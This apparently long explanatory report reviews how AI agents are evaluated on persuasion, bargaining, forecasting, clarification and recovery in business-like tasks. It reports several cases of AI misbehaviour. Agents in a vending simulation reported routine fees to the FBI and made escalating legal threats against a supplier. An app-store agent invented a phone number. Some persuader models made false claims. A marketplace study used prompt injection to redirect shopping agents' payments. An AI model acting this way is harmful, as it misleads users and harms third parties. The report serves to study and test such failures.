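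In the first three experiments, each participant rated a policy proposal, such as raising the state pension age or keeping the monarchy, from 0 to 100. The participant then exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. Six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as persuaders and were instructed to rely on facts and information.

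Each group of human opponents, apart from the ordinary crowd workers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some of the crowd workers had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research. The canvassers, who worked for a British fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

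| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved opinion, compared with the control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best crowd workers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, and their leads over humans are all very unlikely to be due to luck. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans in the first two experiments was above the AI average. The AI models' lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal than among those who already agreed.

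For the coaching, 43 debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but the one-point gain in their persuasiveness could easily be luck. (The table understates how much the gap narrowed. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, its lead went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.)

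Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The checkable claims were not necessarily true, and some of the models were far less accurate than the humans.

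The speed difference mattered more than it would in many jobs because the chat software prevented human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A shopkeeper emailing a supplier, by contrast, has all afternoon to write 300 words and can reuse last year's letter.

The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers or a control model, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers and the canvassers' firm chose this charity because it was the cause the canvassers were best equipped to raise money for. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors. The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and instructed the AI to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

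Compared with the control group, participants gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The difference of 10.8 pence has a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 15.1, so the AI was fairly clearly more persuasive. The claim that it was nearly three times as effective is less certain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. The share of participants who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average donor gave 12.9 pence more.

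In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. Attitudes had largely returned to where they were before the conversations within months, whether people had been persuaded by a human or by AI. Participants in the donation trial received another £1 a median of four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect on how much they gave.

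The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-persuade skilled strangers in one typed conversation when little is at stake. They are much weaker evidence that it can get credit from a supplier, who risks real money, can check the shop's accounts and may care more about whether the shop paid its last invoice than about well-chosen facts. Keeping a customer for a year is also different, because an exaggeration that closes a sale may later lose the customer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that humans might do better face to face. Their participants had signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk, whereas most people who receive a sales email delete it.

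### Bargaining for somebody else

Bargaining needs a counterpart with interests of its own. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents haggled over things that people really owned. Claude, the company's model, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each employee got $100 to trade with and an agent that posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the office chat system without checking back with the employee.

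Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everybody had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus versions, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People in the mixed markets were randomly assigned Opus or the weaker model, Haiku, so their results show how much the model mattered. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. Across the items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimated price differences may be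 somewhat too large, because the agents chose whom to deal with and Opus may have been better at finding keen buyers.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, so a test that relied on customer satisfaction would have missed the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

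Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to the results. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews.

Prices are also an incomplete measure of how well an agent did. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which counts as a completed deal. There was also no human baseline, since nobody bargained for themselves. The traders were colleagues in a friendly market, and none of them had to win back a supplier after a bad week.

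Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave up real goods and people so that they could know the best possible result. In their simulated market, agents shop for up to 100 invented customers, and other agents sell for up to 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, specified what every customer wanted, so they could calculate how much each purchase was worth:

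benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. A customer whose meal costs $20 on average therefore gains $22 by paying $18 at a suitable restaurant, but loses $18 if the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating they asked for.

When the search tool returned the three best matches, agents based on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. With 100 results instead of three, the total benefit fell by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.3% for GPT-4o.

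The agents were also poor at comparing offers. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A real supplier would soon learn to answer at once and charge more. The businesses in this experiment couldn't, because no information carried over from earlier purchases. The test therefore shows a weakness in bargaining but not how much it would cost over three months.

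### Resisting persuasion

Bansal and colleagues used the same market to test whether dishonest businesses could mislead the shopping agents. Some business descriptions contained invented awards or reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The researchers also tried prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in ordinary text. The hidden instruction was to choose a particular restaurant regardless of the alternatives.

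The results varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored fake awards and reviews, but the strongest prompt injection worked on it in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several tactics, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. All these models are at least a year old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

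Even the good results are limited, because each business wrote its false claims once and couldn't change them. A customer who wants free coffee can try flattery and, when that fails, invent a complaint. A harder test would let people keep trying and pay them according to how much they got out of the agent. It would also include honest customers with real complaints, so that an agent couldn't get a perfect score by refusing everybody.

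### Consent

Unlike simulated customers, people need to give consent, and full disclosure can spoil a persuasion experiment. If Hackenburg and colleagues had told participants which partners were AI models, they would have measured attitudes to AI as well as the strength of the arguments. Their participants gave informed consent, and an ethics committee at Oxford and a review board at the AI Security Institute approved the research. Even so, the experiments were designed to shift people's opinions on questions such as assisted suicide, sometimes with false claims. This is less worrying because the shift mostly faded, though nobody knew beforehand that it would.

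The AI Security Institute doesn't allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal information and partly because conversations labelled with how well they persuaded people could help somebody train a more persuasive model. The researchers published 24 example transcripts and measurements from the rest, so outsiders can still check the statistics.

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic told the volunteers that agents would trade their belongings, but did not reveal until after the survey that some of them had a weaker agent in two of the markets. The company limited the harm by making an all-Opus market the real one, so no one lost money because of a weaker agent. Because the participants worked for Anthropic, a promise that refusing would have no consequences matters more than it would with strangers.

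One common compromise is to tell people beforehand that the researchers are withholding some details, and to explain everything afterward. That works for volunteers, but a supplier who answers an agent's email hasn't volunteered, and may spend an afternoon preparing a quote for a customer invented for the test.

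## Testing judgement under uncertainty

Suppose a shopkeeper must decide whether to place a bulk order for a new drink without knowing whether it will sell. The order has a 60% chance of making $500 and a 40% chance of losing $500, so it gains $100 on average (0.6 × 500 − 0.4 × 500). If the shopkeeper could find out in advance whether the drink would sell, they would order only in the good case and gain $300 on average (0.6 × 500). Finding out is therefore worth up to $200, so it would make sense to pay $30 for a trial box that settled the question, but not $250 for a survey that did the same.

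Judgement under uncertainty includes making the choice, deciding whether to gather more facts, and committing an amount that fits how sure one can be. The right amount also depends on how much one can afford to lose. A shop with $5,000 in the bank can afford this order, but a shop with $500 would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

### Why an answer key spoils the test

A benchmark designer who wanted to turn the drink order into a task would need a correct answer. The designer could use what really happened, but if the drink sold poorly, the grader would mark a good bet as a mistake. If it sold well, an agent that ordered without looking at any figures would get full marks.

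If the designer instead states the odds and the possible profit in the task, there is exactly one best answer, but the task then tests arithmetic rather than judgement. A real shopkeeper has to estimate the odds, which is most of the work in making the decision.

Forecasting questions avoid both problems. Agents state probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and researchers score them once the outcomes are known. Nobody can leak the answers in advance, and over many questions the luck mostly averages out.

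### The Brier score

Counting correct yes-or-no predictions is too crude a way to score forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster puts the chance at 70% while another puts it at 99%. Both predict that it will happen, so both are right 70% of the time and score the same, though only the first has the probability right.

The Brier score separates them. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. On average, the two forecasters and one who always says 0.50 would score:

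- **0.70:** 0.7 × 0.30² + 0.3 × 0.70² = 0.21
- **0.99:** 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.99² ≈ 0.29
- **0.50:** 0.7 × 0.50² + 0.3 × 0.50² = 0.25

The overconfident forecaster does worse than the one who knows nothing. More generally, if p is the true chance and f is the forecast:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If an event has probability p and an agent forecasts f, the agent's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where lower is better. The first term comes from the event itself, so no forecaster can reduce it. The second is a penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when f equals p, so an agent can't expect to gain by exaggerating.

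Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. In a spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots held by the platform Metaculus, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as yes, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. A bot that answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely.

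### AI systems against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Half the questions come from databases of things like share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

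Parity with superforecasters came somewhat earlier than the central estimate. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, gets forecasts from several models and combines them. It also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events.

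However, forecasters can see the market price for each of these questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score for simply submitting the market price. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for each question's difficulty, as measured by the market's forecast, and converts them to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores about 50.

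| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| The institute's own baseline models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beats the price when tested alone. Dominus considers it fair to test them alone because other people had already singled them out. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi's system because it did well on the same leaderboard, so luck may still explain part of its result.

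The human scores are also old. They come from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these people worked largely alone, whereas superforecasters do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. Good Judgment has a financial interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that its own comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

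Metaculus's spring tournament has a fresher human baseline. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions at about the same time, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots for the comparison by their results on other questions, so it wasn't picking those that had been lucky on these 99. It combined each side's forecasts and scored the bots on each yes-or-no question as follows:

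score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, this would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did. A year earlier, the average was −20.03, or about 18% less. However, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

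On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and luck can greatly affect the result of a single contest. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster with substantial random errors would beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

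The cup alone is weak evidence, but the three comparisons together are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on clearly defined questions that resolve within months.

### What forecasting leaves out

In a forecasting tournament, someone has already decided which questions are worth asking and what would count as a yes. That takes skill, and Metaculus had to throw out 30 of its 327 questions. In the shop, the agent has to work out for itself that the building's largest tenant might leave by June, from signs such as removal vans outside.

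A shopkeeper also needs forecasts that depend on their own choices, such as how many more coffees the shop would sell if it cut the price by 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expected this ability to improve gradually, but thought it was still below that of top superforecasters.

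Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a shopkeeper who needs to know what a price cut would cause. If the shop tends to cut prices when the office is half empty, low prices will go together with low sales even if the cuts don't drive customers away.

Tournament forecasters also put none of their own money at risk. Two agents might both give the new drink a 60% chance and receive identical Brier scores, even if one orders $500 worth and the other spends the shop's entire $5,000. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, suggests that the main challenge may be working out how to use accurate forecasts rather than producing them.

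Betting is closer to a business decision because the bettor has to choose which questions to bet on and how much to stake. FutureSearch started with $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi, and Hindustan Times reports that its portfolio had grown by 6% since June. But unlike the shop, which has to pay rent every month, a bettor can skip any question.

### Ask, guess or stop

Sometimes an agent lacks a fact that a person knows, such as which coffee its owner means by "the usual coffee" when telling it to place an order. The agent can ask, guess or stop. In a live trial, an agent that submitted an app to Apple's App Store gave a phone number it had made up.

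Researchers test an agent's judgement under uncertainty by removing information from a complete task. *LHAW* (2026) does this with long tasks from existing benchmarks. The missing information can be the goal, a constraint, an input (such as which file to use) or background knowledge. Agents get a tool for asking the user, and *LHAW* records how often they ask, how many questions they ask and how much each question improves the result.

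*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three models on tasks of this kind from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, with 100 sessions for each model:

| Model | Sessions in which it asked | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | Never asked |

The differences are too large to be due to chance, but newer models may behave differently. By the time the agents did ask, they had typically completed almost half of their actions, and a late answer can mean redoing work.

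LHAW sorts gaps in a task's instructions into three kinds: those that make the agent fail, those that lead it to produce something valid but unwanted, and those that are harmless. An agent that asks about harmless gaps wastes the user's time, so a test also needs tasks where the right choice is to continue without asking.

*AM-Bench* (October 2026) presents each of its 48 tasks in a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. If an agent also fails the complete version, the incomplete information probably didn't cause the failure. Different gaps hurt performance in different ways, and the agents' questions had more potential to help with some gaps than with others.

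*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes scoring a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, and uses this score as a reward in training. If an instruction has four equally likely meanings, a question that rules out two scores higher than a question that rules out one.

Judging a question only by how much uncertainty it removes ignores what a wrong guess would cost. "Should the report be called Sales or Revenue?" and "Should I delete the originals?" might remove the same amount of uncertainty, but only the second could prevent a serious loss. A shopkeeper would want an agent to ask whenever the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of the interruption. For example, a 10% chance of a $50 mistake justifies a question that takes a dollar's worth of the shopkeeper's time. LHAW accounts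 for part of this by varying how costly agents believe it is to ask.

Contradictory instructions need separate tests. If an owner tells an agent never to run out of coffee and never to hold more than $200 of stock, and customers buy $300 worth in a busy week, the agent can't satisfy both rules by guessing. A grader would have to give credit for stopping to ask, or for breaking whichever rule is less harmful to break and telling the owner.

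In LHAW, the tool that answers the agent's questions has access to the original, complete instructions. A real shop owner may be asleep, or may never have decided which coffee they want. No owner can say how much iced tea the shop will sell next week, so an agent could ask all the right questions and still be bad at placing orders.

### How many decisions it takes to tell skill from luck

A business's results reflect its decisions, so an evaluator might just count how many turned out well. Suppose half of all stock orders make a profit when somebody picks them at random, and a skilled agent gets 60% right. At the 5% significance level and 80% power, as in the charity example, the number of independent orders needed is:

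n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

That is more than two orders a day in a three-month trial, and probably more consequential decisions than most businesses make in a quarter. With one order a day for 90 days, the test would detect the agent's skill a little under half the time, and with one a week, about 6% of the time. Comparing two agents takes more orders, about 380 each, because luck affects both results.

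The orders also have to be independent, which they rarely are. If the agent orders five cold drinks before a heatwave, all five will probably sell. If orders come in groups of five and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the number needed triples to about 580 (194 × (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

An advantage of forecasts is that agents can make hundreds of them in a few months, but luck affects the scores too. When an event with a 70% chance happens, a forecaster who said 99% gets a better Brier score than one who said 70%. Even after ten events that each have a 70% chance, the overconfident forecaster has about a 15% chance of being ahead. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 297 questions weren't enough to separate the top ten bots clearly.

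Luck is especially misleading when people notice a result only because it is extreme. According to Hindustan Times, one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is just under 16 doublings. If a million people each bet everything on each of 16 fair coin tosses, about 15 of them would win every time. Real bettors don't behave like that, and skill may well explain much of this fortune. Two of Preseen's bots also finished second and fifth out of 173 in Metaculus's spring tournament, which is better evidence of skill because Metaculus published the losers' scores as well.

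A simulation can remove much of the luck by replaying the same decision. Astral Codex Ten describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts about cause and effect. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play from there many times to see the range of outcomes. An evaluator could do the same with a simulated shop if its customers were realistic enough.

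### Grading the decision instead of the outcome

The alternative is to judge the decision itself. An expert reads the log up to the point where the agent placed the order and assesses whether the order was sensible. The expert looks at whether the agent checked past sales, whether it considered a trial box, and whether the shop could survive if the drink didn't sell. The expert shouldn't know how the order turned out, because knowing that 400 cans went unsold would make it harder to judge the decision fairly.

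Experts sometimes misjudge decisions, but judging decisions by their outcomes is also unreliable. Suppose good decisions turn out well 60% of the time, bad ones turn out well 40% of the time, and an expert judges decisions correctly 80% of the time. Judging them by their results would be correct only 60% of the time. By the same formula as before, an evaluator would need about 540 outcomes, but only about 60 expert verdicts, to distinguish an agent that makes good decisions 80% of the time from one that makes them 50% of the time.

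The main weakness of this method is that graders disagree, as experts do even when grading finished professional work. Some disagreement is tolerable. Even two experts who are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 32% of decisions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) if their mistakes are unrelated, and averaging several verdicts reduces the error.

Errors that graders share are worse than individual errors, because averaging scores doesn't remove them. If every expert prefers cautious choices, an overly cautious agent will score well while the shop misses its best opportunities. Graders may also be swayed by how well an agent explains its choices, and AI models have already out-argued champion debaters in typed conversations. When experts disagree about whether an order was sensible, there is no answer key to settle who is right.

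## Testing recovery after a disruption

Even a sensible order can go wrong. The supplier may send the wrong drink or go out of business the next day, and how much the shop loses then depends on how soon the agent notices and what it does next. An evaluator can test this by causing a disruption on purpose. There are four main kinds, and they call for different abilities:

- The agent makes an error of its own, such as ordering 400 cans instead of 40. It has to notice without anybody pointing it out, and doubt its own earlier reasoning.
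- A tool fails. If a payment page times out, the agent has to find out whether the payment went through before it tries again, or it may pay twice.
- The world changes. The only coffee supplier closes, or the landlord bans hot food. The agent did nothing wrong and its tools work, but its plan no longer fits.
- The agent loses memory or records, such as its list of suppliers. It has to realise what is missing and piece it together from old emails and bank statements.

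An agent can find these hard to tell apart. If it loses its credentials, as one did in the App Store trial, it may see only a failed login and blame the website.

Few benchmarks include disruptions like a supplier closing, because each task starts from scratch in an environment that doesn't change on its own, and most runs are too short for such events. These choices make results easier to compare. If a supplier closed on day 30 of every agent's run, one agent might have a full stockroom and another a nearly empty one, so the difference in their losses would partly reflect what they happened to have ordered before the closure.

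### Two hundred steps

Recovery matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single uncorrected error ruins the task, it completes a 200-step task only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it repairs 80% of its errors, 0.2% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes the task 67% of the time (0.998²⁰⁰). Without repairs, it would have to make a fifth as many errors to do as well.

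Repairs also add steps. The agent makes two errors on average in 200 steps. If each takes ten extra steps to fix, the task grows to about 220 steps and the success rate falls to 64%.

These calculations assume that steps are independent, meaning that an error on one step doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. In practice, some runs go better than others. If half of an agent's runs have a 100% success rate per step and the other half have 98%, the average is still 99%, but without repairs the agent completes the task 51% of the time instead of 13%.

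Errors can also cause more errors, and the misunderstanding behind an error can keep the agent from repairing it. An agent that misreads delivery dates will make mistakes with every delivery and look for the cause in the wrong place. Its 80% repair rate might mean that it fixes nearly all its typing slips and almost none of its misunderstandings. If so, the 67% figure is far too optimistic for a task where misunderstandings are the main danger.

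### A vending machine and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early test of agents running a business over a long period, showed how much damage one misunderstanding can do. It gave agents a simulated vending machine and $500 to test whether an agent that could do each part of the job would keep doing it for months.

The agents searched for products, ordered them by email and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a second agent did the physical work, such as stocking the machine. A formula calculated daily sales from prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products. The machine had a daily operating fee of $2. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson scored each run by net worth, which was cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price.

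They ran every model five times. The human baseline comes from one person who played for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |

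Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average but made money in only three of its five runs. The human thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm that.

Most collapses began when a supplier's email gave an expected delivery date and the agent assumed the goods would be there that morning, though they might arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, but the goods had not arrived, so the attempt failed. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

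In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got the rules wrong and acted as if ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that the business had closed, and when the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. Over a series of emails, it shortened its notice of legal action from 30 days to one second and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

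The worst o3-mini run is the clearest evidence that an agent's steps are not independent. After a similar mix-up over a delivery, the agent began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. If each step had a 99% chance of success regardless of what came before, a run of failures that long would essentially never happen.

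One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did recover. At message 245, it declared that its business had failed. At around message 1,081, it noticed that the delivery email had arrived after its attempt to stock the machine, so it tried again and made some sales.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain the collapses. The agents could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they had saved, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after it reached that limit. Across the nine models, the correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.17, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries that it never read again. Deleting them halfway through would have been a poor test of recovery from lost records, because the agent wasn't using them.

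### Suppliers that fail

All those models are long out of date. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of seven real vending machines (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025) and made the simulation harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the new difficulties, including dishonest suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Each run lasts a simulated year, and a model's score is its average bank balance at the end of five runs.

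The new version also demands more of an agent's memory. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the year but can see only about 69,000 at a time. It has to use its note and reminder tools well to remember details from months earlier, such as which supplier cheated it.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports one such test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, which disrupted its rivals without a designer having to script the event. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

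An average that high would be hard to reach if most runs collapsed in the first few weeks, so the best agents have probably become much better at keeping a simulated business going. They may still be far from running it well. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, though nobody has achieved this, and the estimate assumes a machine without competitors.

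A final balance also can't show how well an agent recovers. Two agents might both finish with $11,000, one after losing its main supplier and quickly finding another, and the other after choosing a dependable supplier at the start. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark with several sites, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It points to benchmarks that also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

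### Injected faults

A more controlled approach is to run the same tasks with and without a fault. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this as part of a larger study of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time it attempts a task;
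- robustness: whether it still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that does.

The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by browsing the web and working with files. They ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the consistency of the outcome is:

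consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is meant to separate reliability from ability.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that all the models were noticeably better at solving a task at least once than at solving it every time. Two benchmarks with one scaffold each can't establish that this holds for agents in general. The researchers keep safety out of the average because it could hide one disaster among 99 harmless runs.

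To test robustness to faults, researchers disrupted 20% of tool calls, mostly with timeouts, server errors and rate limits. Each agent's score was its accuracy with these faults divided by its accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1.

This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, and these retries succeed 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes ten calls in a task has about a 19% chance of seeing a fault, and if it then repeats the call, the repeat will almost certainly succeed.

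The measure is also relative to the agent's normal performance. The *Claude 3 Haiku* page of the Princeton researchers' dashboard shows a perfect score for handling faults on τ-bench, although the model's accuracy there was 20.5%, so it had few successes that faults could turn into failures.

The results on predictability may be more relevant to recovery, because an agent has to suspect that something is wrong before it can fix it. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were after each task. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, models had not clearly improved at making this distinction over the two years, though they had become better at estimating their overall success rate. For example, an agent may know that it gets about one refund in five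 wrong but not know which ones to check.

### Redesigned apps and hidden constraints

A supplier's new website can disrupt an agent as much as a broken one. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces six simple apps, including a calendar, a map and a shop, whose appearance and content researchers can change. The study tested seven agents on 15 easy tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in versions of the apps with dark colours, hard-to-read fonts, German text or misleading descriptions.

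Most agents were fairly stable within one version of the apps, but many agents' success rates differed by more than 50% between versions. The average success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model, ranged from 4% to 63%. Running the same tasks in only one version would have revealed little of this variation.

However, each run started from a reset state and kept the same app design throughout. *OpenApps* therefore tests whether agents can cope with an unfamiliar app, not whether they notice that a familiar one has changed. Researchers could use the same software to test that by moving the checkout button after an agent had placed ten orders.

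*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives agents new information while they work. It has 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. An agent proposes a plan, and if the plan breaks a hidden constraint, a simulated user reveals that constraint. The user might say that there is no iron at home, or that they don't want to use anything that gets very hot. The agent then revises its plan and may run into another constraint. In the main test, each task had about 20 constraints on what was available and 22 on what the user would accept, though agents learned only of those their plans broke.

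AI judges also rated each plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools were available, whether they could have the intended effect, whether the plan would achieve the goal and whether it was safe. To pass, a plan needed an average of at least 4 on each criterion.

| Model | Final plan broke no constraints | Final plan also passed the quality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85% | 62% |
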